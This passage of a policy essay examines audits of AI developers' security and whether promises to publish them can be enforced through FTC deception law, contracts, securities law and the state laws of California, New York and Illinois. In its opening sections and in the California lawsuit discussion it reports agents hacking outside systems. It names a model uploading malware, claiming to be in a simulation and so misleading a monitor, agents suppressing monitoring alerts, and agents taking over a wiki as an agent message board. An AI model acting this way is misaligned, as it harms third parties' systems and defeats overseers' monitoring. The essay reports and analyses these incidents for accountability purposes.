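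Anthropic then tested its repairs against the incidents and published an unfavourable result. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but new monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. In the imaginary audit, the repair would have failed its retest and the finding would stay open. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but a company that wanted only to look good would have left the results out.

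The promised outside check is METR's investigation of the incidents. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information. It was to run for eight weeks, until 4 November if it began on the day of the announcement, with an option to extend. A limited search of news coverage up to early December found no published report from the investigation.

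Two other METR documents are easy to confuse with its investigation of the hacking incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal risk report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR's November report on the pace of development at Anthropic is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

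METR's report, when it appears, may not show whether the repairs work. Anthropic describes METR's task as investigating the incidents, and doesn't mention testing the new sandboxes or checking the outside testers' compliance. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a company report "in the coming weeks" that would include new security measures, ETV Bharat reported. The company's report would be more useful if it also gave the status of every measure from August.

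### A public dashboard for flaws in other people's software

Anthropic already publishes this kind of status report about flaws that Claude finds in widely used open-source software. Its dashboard tracks each flaw from discovery to repair, with separate totals for possible flaws, reports sent to the software's maintainers, reports the maintainers have acknowledged, and flaws they have patched (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms help sort the findings.

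The dashboard solves a problem that developers' own audits share, which is how to prove that a finding existed without revealing it. Anthropic writes a document describing the flaw and calculates its hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the document. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. The public then learns more in stages:

1. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, only the hash and its date are public.
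2. Once it has sent the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the software's name and the type of flaw, and usually publishes the original document. Anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the text.

Anthropic never deletes a hash from the public ledger. If it withdraws a finding or discovers that the finding is a duplicate, it marks the entry. The dashboard also shows up to three separate severity ratings, from Claude, the security firm and the maintainer, so readers can see when the maintainer considers a flaw less serious than the firm did.

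The totals still need careful reading because what they count can change. Three of them, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, were lower in the 2 November update than a month before, because Anthropic had found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, along with some withdrawn findings. The results of a separate Anthropic study could accurately be summarized with either of two totals, depending on which bugs are counted. Its tests found 316 distinct bugs beyond the ones the researchers were looking for, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which left 127 for Anthropic to report.

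Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when a patch appears after the flaw is reported. The definition doesn't require anyone to confirm that the patch works, so in the imaginary audit a flaw would count as patched on 19 June, when the developer reported a repair, not on 8 July, when the assessor confirmed it.

### Counting a developer's own findings

A developer could publish a similar ledger of findings about its own security. The hashes would reveal nothing, and totals by severity would help an attacker little. Maintainers and security firms can contradict Anthropic about a flaw in open-source software, but usually only the developer and its assessor know about a weakness in the developer's own network. The assessor should therefore publish the hashes and decide when a finding is closed.

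Developers would also be tempted to improve a published count instead of their security. Suppose an audit records four serious findings, 16 moderate ones and 40 minor ones. If the developer closes all the minor findings and 10 of the moderate ones, it can announce that it has closed 83 per cent, even though every serious weakness is still open. It can then reclassify three of the serious findings as moderate and report only one serious finding. Publishing totals by severity, using the assessor's original ratings, prevents both. If the developer disagrees with a rating, the ledger can show both ratings, as Anthropic's dashboard does.

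Average repair times can be misleading. A developer that repairs ten findings in ten days each and still has an eleventh open after 300 days can truthfully report an average of ten days, because the eleventh has no repair time yet. The age of the oldest open serious finding is a better measure. Counts of findings can also mislead, because a developer that doubles its testing will probably find more weaknesses and look worse than a rival that stopped testing. The ledger should therefore record the amount of testing as well.

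Staff can also close a finding without fixing the problem by declaring it a false alarm. Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. OpenAI's 30-minute rule creates a similar temptation, because the on-call team can avoid pausing an important run by deciding that the alert is false. An assessor could check for this by reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts.

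A public list of failures is incomplete if the developer leaves any out. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that one of its models had taken over a wiki page as a message board for agents. The company is now working on a framework for disclosing such incidents. An assessor with access to its internal incident records could compare them with the public list and report how many incidents were missing.

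## Whether a promise to publish can be enforced

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its framework for disclosing incidents. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, which cites Reuters. Such a promise can influence a developer even if nobody can sue over it, because rivals may copy it until a company that refuses to make it looks suspicious. That doesn't mean a court or regulator could make the developer keep its word. So far, promises about outside audits have spread among the leading developers but have created very few legal duties.

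### From the 2023 commitments to the first agreements

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have outsiders try to make their models misbehave, and to protect unreleased model weights against intruders and dishonest staff. They did not promise to let anyone audit that protection. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and it covered matters such as a model's capabilities and limits. The companies meant to follow all eight commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

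At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed to publish safety frameworks and to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks, "if at all". A company could meet that commitment by saying that no outsiders were involved.

| Date | Who promised | Outside examination | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Attacks on models by outside testers | Reports on models' capabilities, limits and safety tests |
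| May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul summit | An explanation of outsiders' role, if any | Safety frameworks |
| September 2026 | The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators' freedom to publish key findings |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies, in the White House Accord | An independent auditor or evaluator of safety controls | None in the clauses that the press quoted |
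| November 2026 | OpenAI, in agreements with four assessors | Selected models, systems and questions | Some public reports, with redactions |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with audits more directly than the 2023 commitments did. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the two-page accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

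The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main clauses. Each company agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the quoted clauses gives the public a right to see a report. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. A company could therefore keep its promise without publishing anything.

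The Accord has still had some influence. In November, OpenAI cited it as one reason for its agreements with four assessors, which do provide for public reports. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI did not go that far. Publication rules have also changed. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published, according to METR (2026). By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo Research explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

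It is too early to call this an industry norm. The agreements that became public in the autumn were OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and both companies had recently admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, but they may settle for audits that only their boards read.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The older commitments have been in place long enough to test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found them too vague to mark as kept or broken, so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* they turned each of 30 excerpts from the text into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed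 that it had done what the excerpt described, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

The 16 companies averaged only 17 per cent on the commitment to secure model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Each company could earn one point for describing its security practices for weights, one for its detection of insider threats and one for its limits on staff access. Together the companies earned about eight of the 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI must have earned all of these, out of a possible 15.

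These scores measure disclosure and may reflect little about security. The companies hadn't promised to publish anything about how they protect model weights, and Wang and colleagues accept that they may have stayed silent for security reasons. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero hardly develop models. High scores are also ambiguous, because a company might have done the same things without making a commitment.

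The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on voluntary promises. Seventeen months after the first companies promised to protect their weights, their public documents usually didn't show whether they had. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, for instance six months after signing. An auditor's published opinion would be good evidence, but the quoted clauses of the Accord call only for the audit, not for publishing the opinion.

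### Promises withdrawn and powers left unused

A developer can also change a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer might only put a less careful one ahead. But competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and the promise was supposed to withstand it.

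An internal body may not use the power it is given. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, has the right to demand an outside audit. No such demand has become public, even after the incidents of summer 2026. The trustees may have thought it unnecessary once Anthropic had invited METR to investigate. They may also have threatened an audit privately.

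### Deception law

The FTC enforces the American law against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- the company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead;
- consumers who behaved reasonably would have been misled;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

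The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that an express claim is material, although the company can try to show otherwise.

Materiality may be the hardest condition to meet for an audit of model weights, because customers care more about their own documents than about the theft of an unreleased model. The people a stolen model would hurt may have bought nothing from the developer, in which case they weren't misled into a purchase.

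The FTC has applied this law to a false claim about outside checks. TRUSTe awarded seals to websites after examining their privacy practices, and told the public that it recertified each site every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The claim was easy to disprove from TRUSTe's own records, but the public couldn't see them.

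The FTC brought a case in 2020 against Zoom, the video-meeting company, which had told users since at least 2016 that it offered end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants in a meeting hold the keys. Zoom also held keys, which could have given it access to what people said. In the settlement, it agreed to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Both cases were about false claims a company had made about what it was already doing, not about a plan it had failed to carry out.

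States have similar laws and have been the more active enforcers against OpenAI. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued the company and its chief executive, alleging, among other things, that they falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) demanded documents from OpenAI in an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to chatbot users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suits show that state officials are willing to treat safety claims as deception, though none of them is about an audit.

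A developer's blog post about safety might count as commercial speech even if it isn't a conventional advertisement. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held, over Nike's objection, that the company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included its customers. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, had sued over the statements, and the case settled before any court decided whether they were false. California's voters later limited private suits to people who have lost money or property. Kasky did not claim to have lost either, so a case like his would probably need a public prosecutor today.

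### Consent orders

The FTC usually can't recover money for a first deception of this kind. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's usual route to court doesn't allow it. The agency's stronger tool is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company, typically for 20 years. The FTC can obtain one if it has reason to believe that the company broke the law and the company agrees to the order. If the FTC later needs to enforce the order, it has to prove only that the company broke it. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, so repeated violations can cost much more. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated its 2012 order.

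A consent order could turn a vague promise into an exact duty, such as publishing the scope, opinion and number of open serious findings within 60 days of every audit. The FTC would have to specifically ask for publication, because the assessments it orders normally go to the agency. The main limitation is that the public gets this protection only after a company has probably broken the law once.

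### Contracts

A claim for breach of contract requires an agreement in which each side gave something, and a breach of its terms. Substantial damages also require a loss. A promise on a developer's website usually fails the first requirement because its readers gave nothing in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone relied on it, the company should have expected this, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. A bank that chose a developer because of its promised audit, and later spent $3 million moving to another, might have a case, but a resident who merely felt reassured would not.

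Large customers can avoid the problem by requiring publication in their contracts. For example, a clause could require the developer to publish, by 30 June each year, an independent opinion on how it stores model weights. If the developer missed the date, the customer could easily prove a breach but might struggle to prove a loss. A court might award almost nothing to a customer that pays $2 million a year if the service works as well as before. The contract should therefore let the customer leave with a refund, or set a sum that the developer owes for each week of delay. Courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment.

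The customer can also waive the clause. A developer that regretted its promise could offer a discount or a private copy of the report in return, and most customers would lose nothing by accepting. The public would then have no access to the report and usually couldn't enforce the promise, since commercial contracts commonly exclude claims by outsiders.

Misleading the US government carries more legal risk than misleading most other customers. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims to get public money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming to follow recognised security standards. The same law could apply to a developer that falsely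 certified an audit to win a government contract.

An assessor's contract may be more useful than any customer's. If the developer has already agreed that the assessor may publish by a certain date, the assessor doesn't need a court to force the developer to publish, and the developer would have to go to court to stop the report. This depends on the publication rights the assessor negotiated at the start and on its willingness to annoy a company that controls its future access.

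### Securities law

A promise to publish an audit may also reach investors. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, private investors have to prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
- they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares;
- the falsehood caused them a loss.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

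A company usually isn't liable under this rule for staying silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the rule's ban on misleading statements over a pure omission, but they can sue over a half-truth. A developer that never mentions audits is therefore less exposed to such a suit than one that publicizes a favourable audit and withholds two bad ones.

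The risk rises when a company first sells shares to the public. The company can be liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if it acted honestly. Congress protects many predictions from private suits if the company adds meaningful warnings, but not predictions made in an initial public offering. Warnings still help there because courts apply a similar doctrine of their own. ITPro describes OpenAI as heading for a public listing. If so, its lawyers have a strong reason to check each safety claim.

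General statements rarely lead to liability. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes how a federal court in California dismissed an investors' suit over a software company's claims about its AI products. The court treated some of the statements as predictions with adequate warnings and the rest, including "We feel good about our ability to compete," as too vague to mislead investors.

The case closest to a security audit is the SEC's October 2023 suit against the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security. Hackers working for Russia had hidden malicious code in the company's Orion product and used it to enter customers' networks. SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website that claimed good password practices and access controls, and the SEC alleged that internal documents showed serious failures in both.

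In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He considered the statements about security in press releases and podcasts too general to support a fraud claim. He let the claim about the Security Statement continue because the statement described specific practices that the company said it already followed. The statement could support a fraud claim even though the company wrote it mainly for customers, because investors could read it too.

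The SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025, and said that its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. The 2024 ruling is a helpful guide to what companies can safely claim, but other courts don't have to follow it. The outcome also shows how much this route depends on the SEC's priorities, which can change during a case.

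### Three ways to word a claim

Suppose a developer has never had an independent audit, and on 1 March it puts one of the following sentences on its website.

| Wording | What a regulator would have to prove | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We take security seriously" | That readers would take this as a specific claim, and that the claim is false | Probably none |
| "We intend to publish an independent audit" | That the company had no such intention on 1 March, or later dropped it and left the sentence up | Budgets, board minutes and messages to possible auditors |
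| "An independent audit found our controls effective" | That no audit reached this conclusion | The missing report |

A statement like "We take security seriously", which lawyers call puffery, is nearly impossible to disprove, since even a careless company can point to a security team and a budget.

A company that says "We intend to publish an independent audit" is describing its state of mind. An English judge, Lord Justice Bowen, explained in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so a company that never meant to publish has lied. But if no audit appears, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the company lied or changed its mind. For example, if it asked two auditors for prices in February, made the statement on 1 March and cancelled the project in September because of the cost, the statement was true when the company made it.

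If the sentence stayed on the website until the end of December, it was false for about four months. The company could have avoided this by deleting it in September. **A company may therefore be liable under deception law for leaving an old promise in place, but often not for withdrawing it.** Withdrawing a promise can still be unlawful if people gave something up in reliance on it. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, a seller of educational products, for applying a new privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. Readers of a promise to publish an audit have seldom given up anything comparable.

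The statement "An independent audit found our controls effective" is about the past and present, so the company can't defend it by claiming to have changed its mind. The FTC's policy on advertising also requires companies to have the evidence they cite at the time they cite it. A regulator can ask for the report to check whether the company has it.

Even this wording leaves room for evasion. If an auditor had approved the controls around a customer service but never looked at the model weights, the sentence would be literally true. Regulators judge a statement's overall impression, so they could still call it misleading. But they would first have to show that readers took "our controls" to include the weights. Publishing the audit's scope would prevent most of that argument.

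The promises of September 2026 mostly express intentions. In the Accord, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If a signatory still had no outside auditor two years later, a regulator would have to argue about what the commitment implied and when it fell due. The regulator would have a simpler argument if the company had announced that it was "in compliance with the Accord", because that would be a false statement about the present.

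Regulators have already dealt with voluntary schemes in this way. Privacy Shield was a voluntary agreement that let American companies handle Europeans' personal data. If a company falsely claimed in public to participate, the FTC could act, and it brought dozens of cases under Privacy Shield and its predecessor. On a similar register for the Accord, each signatory could certify every year that an independent auditor had finished its work, and link to the published summary. Joining would still be voluntary, but a false certificate would be fairly easy to prosecute.

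### The FTC's inquiry and California's suit

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns their internal privacy and security practices, according to Infobae. The FTC can demand documents, so it might obtain unpublished audit reports and compare them with the companies' claims. An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and it can end without charges.

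California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September into the Hugging Face incident and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Only one of the complaint's two claims depends on what OpenAI told the public.

The state's first claim against OpenAI is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), one of the disputed assurances was that OpenAI ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant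 oversight.

That assurance describes existing practice, like the claims in SolarWinds' Security Statement, so California can compare it with OpenAI's admissions. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI conceded after the Hugging Face incident that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. It also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. "Constant oversight" would be hard to reconcile with these gaps in monitoring, though OpenAI could more easily defend "strict", which is a matter of degree.

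The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. This claim rests on the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created for other people's computers. The state could win it even if OpenAI had never made a public statement about safety, so it offers a remedy to people whom deception law tends to neglect. A victory for California therefore might not establish anything about whether promises can be enforced.

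The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation on each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every misleading message to the public separately, they could be far higher. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at only $1,250 for each violation.

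OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to technical and independent reports the company had published since July. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's assurances were true. As of mid-November, the case was at its earliest stage and no court had ruled on the allegations.

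### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

A serious objection to enforcing promises is that companies can respond by making fewer of them. A lawyer who had followed SolarWinds would probably advise a developer to replace "we will publish an independent audit by June" with "we take security seriously". The suit against OpenAI could encourage similar caution about disclosure. Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admission in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and on a research report the company published a month later.

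Saying little hasn't protected OpenAI either. In its complaint, the state criticises the company's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said it couldn't tell how large the problem was because of unanswered questions. A company that withholds its records may therefore face a broader suit.

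An example shows when enforcement would do more harm than good. Suppose 100 companies are deciding whether to promise to publish an audit report, and a company publishes only if it has made the promise. Half would break the promise 5 per cent of the time, and the other half 60 per cent. Making the promise earns a company 10 points of goodwill.

If nobody enforces promises, all 100 companies make one, and about 68 reports appear. Suppose instead that a company loses 30 points for breaking a promise. A reliable company expects to lose 1.5 points and still promises, but an unreliable one expects to lose 18, so it makes no promise. Companies then keep 95 per cent of the promises they make, up from 68 per cent, but only about 48 reports appear.

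The result changes if unreliable companies can fail less often by trying harder, for instance by hiring the auditor earlier. If they cut their failure rate to 20 per cent, they expect to lose only 6 points, so they promise too, and about 88 reports appear. Enforcement therefore helps most when companies can control whether they keep the promise.

This is the best reply to the objection, because publication, unlike security, is largely within a developer's control. A developer can do its best and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, so a strict penalty for breaking a promise of security would mainly encourage it to keep quiet. But it can nearly always publish the auditor's opinion by an agreed date, even when the opinion is bad. Regulators could therefore be strict about whether a company published what it promised and more lenient about weaknesses it openly reported.

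The reply is weaker for a developer that expects a bad audit. Publishing the audit would expose the developer to the lawsuits it feared, so it would still do better not to promise. Enforcing voluntary promises would not affect that developer, which may have the weakest security.

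## Laws that require audits or their publication

A law can require a developer to undergo an audit and publish it, even if the developer would never promise to do either. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass such a law, according to DLA Piper (2026), and its audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. California and New York require developers to publish their own accounts of their precautions. The European Union requires them to give most of the information to a regulator. A bill in Congress would go further than any of these laws.

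The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that builds one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

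### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff.

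The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and describe how third parties were involved. A sentence such as "two outside organisations tested this model" would probably be enough to describe that involvement. The developer doesn't have to publish the testers' own account of what they found. Because the duty concerns assessments of a model's catastrophic risk, a company could probably leave out a poor audit of its internal network.

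California's legislators had considered requiring audits before. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists annual independent audits among the features of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) outlines the August 2025 draft of SB 53, which also had a section on independent audits. The legislature removed that section before the final vote.

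A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under general deception law, a regulator has to show that a claim about model weights mattered to consumers. SB 53 doesn't require this, so the state could act on a false claim about an audit even if no customer cared about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

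Under SB 53, large developers can also be penalised for failing to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a framework states, "We will publish an independent audit of our weight storage by 30 June each year." If 30 June passes without a report, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company never meant to publish one. **SB 53 can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty if the developer puts it in its framework.** The developer can still amend the framework to withdraw the promise, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Cautious lawyers will presumably try to keep audit promises out of the document.

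New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts required a yearly independent audit, but the final law does not. Illinois's audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). After the governor negotiated amendments, the RAISE Act came to resemble California's SB 53, with published frameworks, transparency reports and similar redaction rules. It is stricter in some respects. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

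### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. The bills regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them.

SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set the criteria for this status and the procedures for revoking it, for instance after a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit. Each organisation must send a yearly report to the agency and the legislature. That report covers its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but not the results of its audits. It can be redacted on the same grounds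 as a developer's documents under SB 53.

An early draft of the bill would have given developers certified by an approved organisation a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier, because any approved certificate would have brought the same protection. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut. Under the final law, a court may consider the audit as evidence but needn't treat it as decisive.

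AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count, but a study of how a model behaves might not.

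Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), the auditor's report must state the audit's scope, the results and their basis, suitable remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, which can keep it private. The public sees only the register, which lists each auditor's name, qualifications and standard procedures, and auditors may remove trade secrets from their entries.

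The independence rules address several problems that have already arisen. Auditors may not examine their own work, and their staff may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during an audit. Anyone who held a relevant job there in the past 12 months can't join the audit team. An auditor must refuse the work if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture might struggle to meet that standard at Anthropic, its commercial partner, if its embedded evaluation there counted as a covered audit. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

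Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. This suits a firm that already does SOC 2 work, but those standards include little guidance on how to test an AI developer. Hiring an accounting firm also doesn't guarantee that an audit will catch problems, as shown by PwC's approval of Facebook's privacy controls in 2017.

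### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit to the disclosures that California and New York require. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with AI companies' backing, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

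The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, disclosures and truthful statements. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the audit's result.

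The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions", together with a high-level summary of the findings. The developer doesn't need the auditor's permission, and the auditor has no separate right to publish. Since the developer is responsible for the summary, readers should check it against the report.

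These requirements cover about half of the features that make a report informative. Readers would learn the methods, the conflicts of interest and where the redactions are, but not necessarily how severe each deviation was, how confident the auditor was or what it couldn't check. Illinois requires publication but not a list of limitations, while California requires the list but not publication. The two states' duties overlap so much that one report might satisfy both if a California-registered auditor checked a developer's compliance with both laws.

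Part of the audit would concern security, because the framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The auditor therefore has a reason to examine how the developer stores weights and contains agents. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and the Act doesn't set a minimum standard of security.

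Suppose one developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and the auditor finds that 3 per cent of copies lacked a second approval. A rival promises only to "review access to the weights periodically", and does so once a year. If the auditor considers the first developer's deviation material, that developer has to publish it, while the rival gets a clean report despite weaker security. The next year, the first developer could get a clean report by weakening its promise. It would have to publish a justification, which might embarrass it, but a vague reference to operational flexibility might be enough. PwC's assessment of Facebook had the same weakness.

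The Act gives the auditor access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to computer systems. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Under these terms, an auditor could check written policies thoroughly but might have trouble testing whether an employee can copy the model weights.

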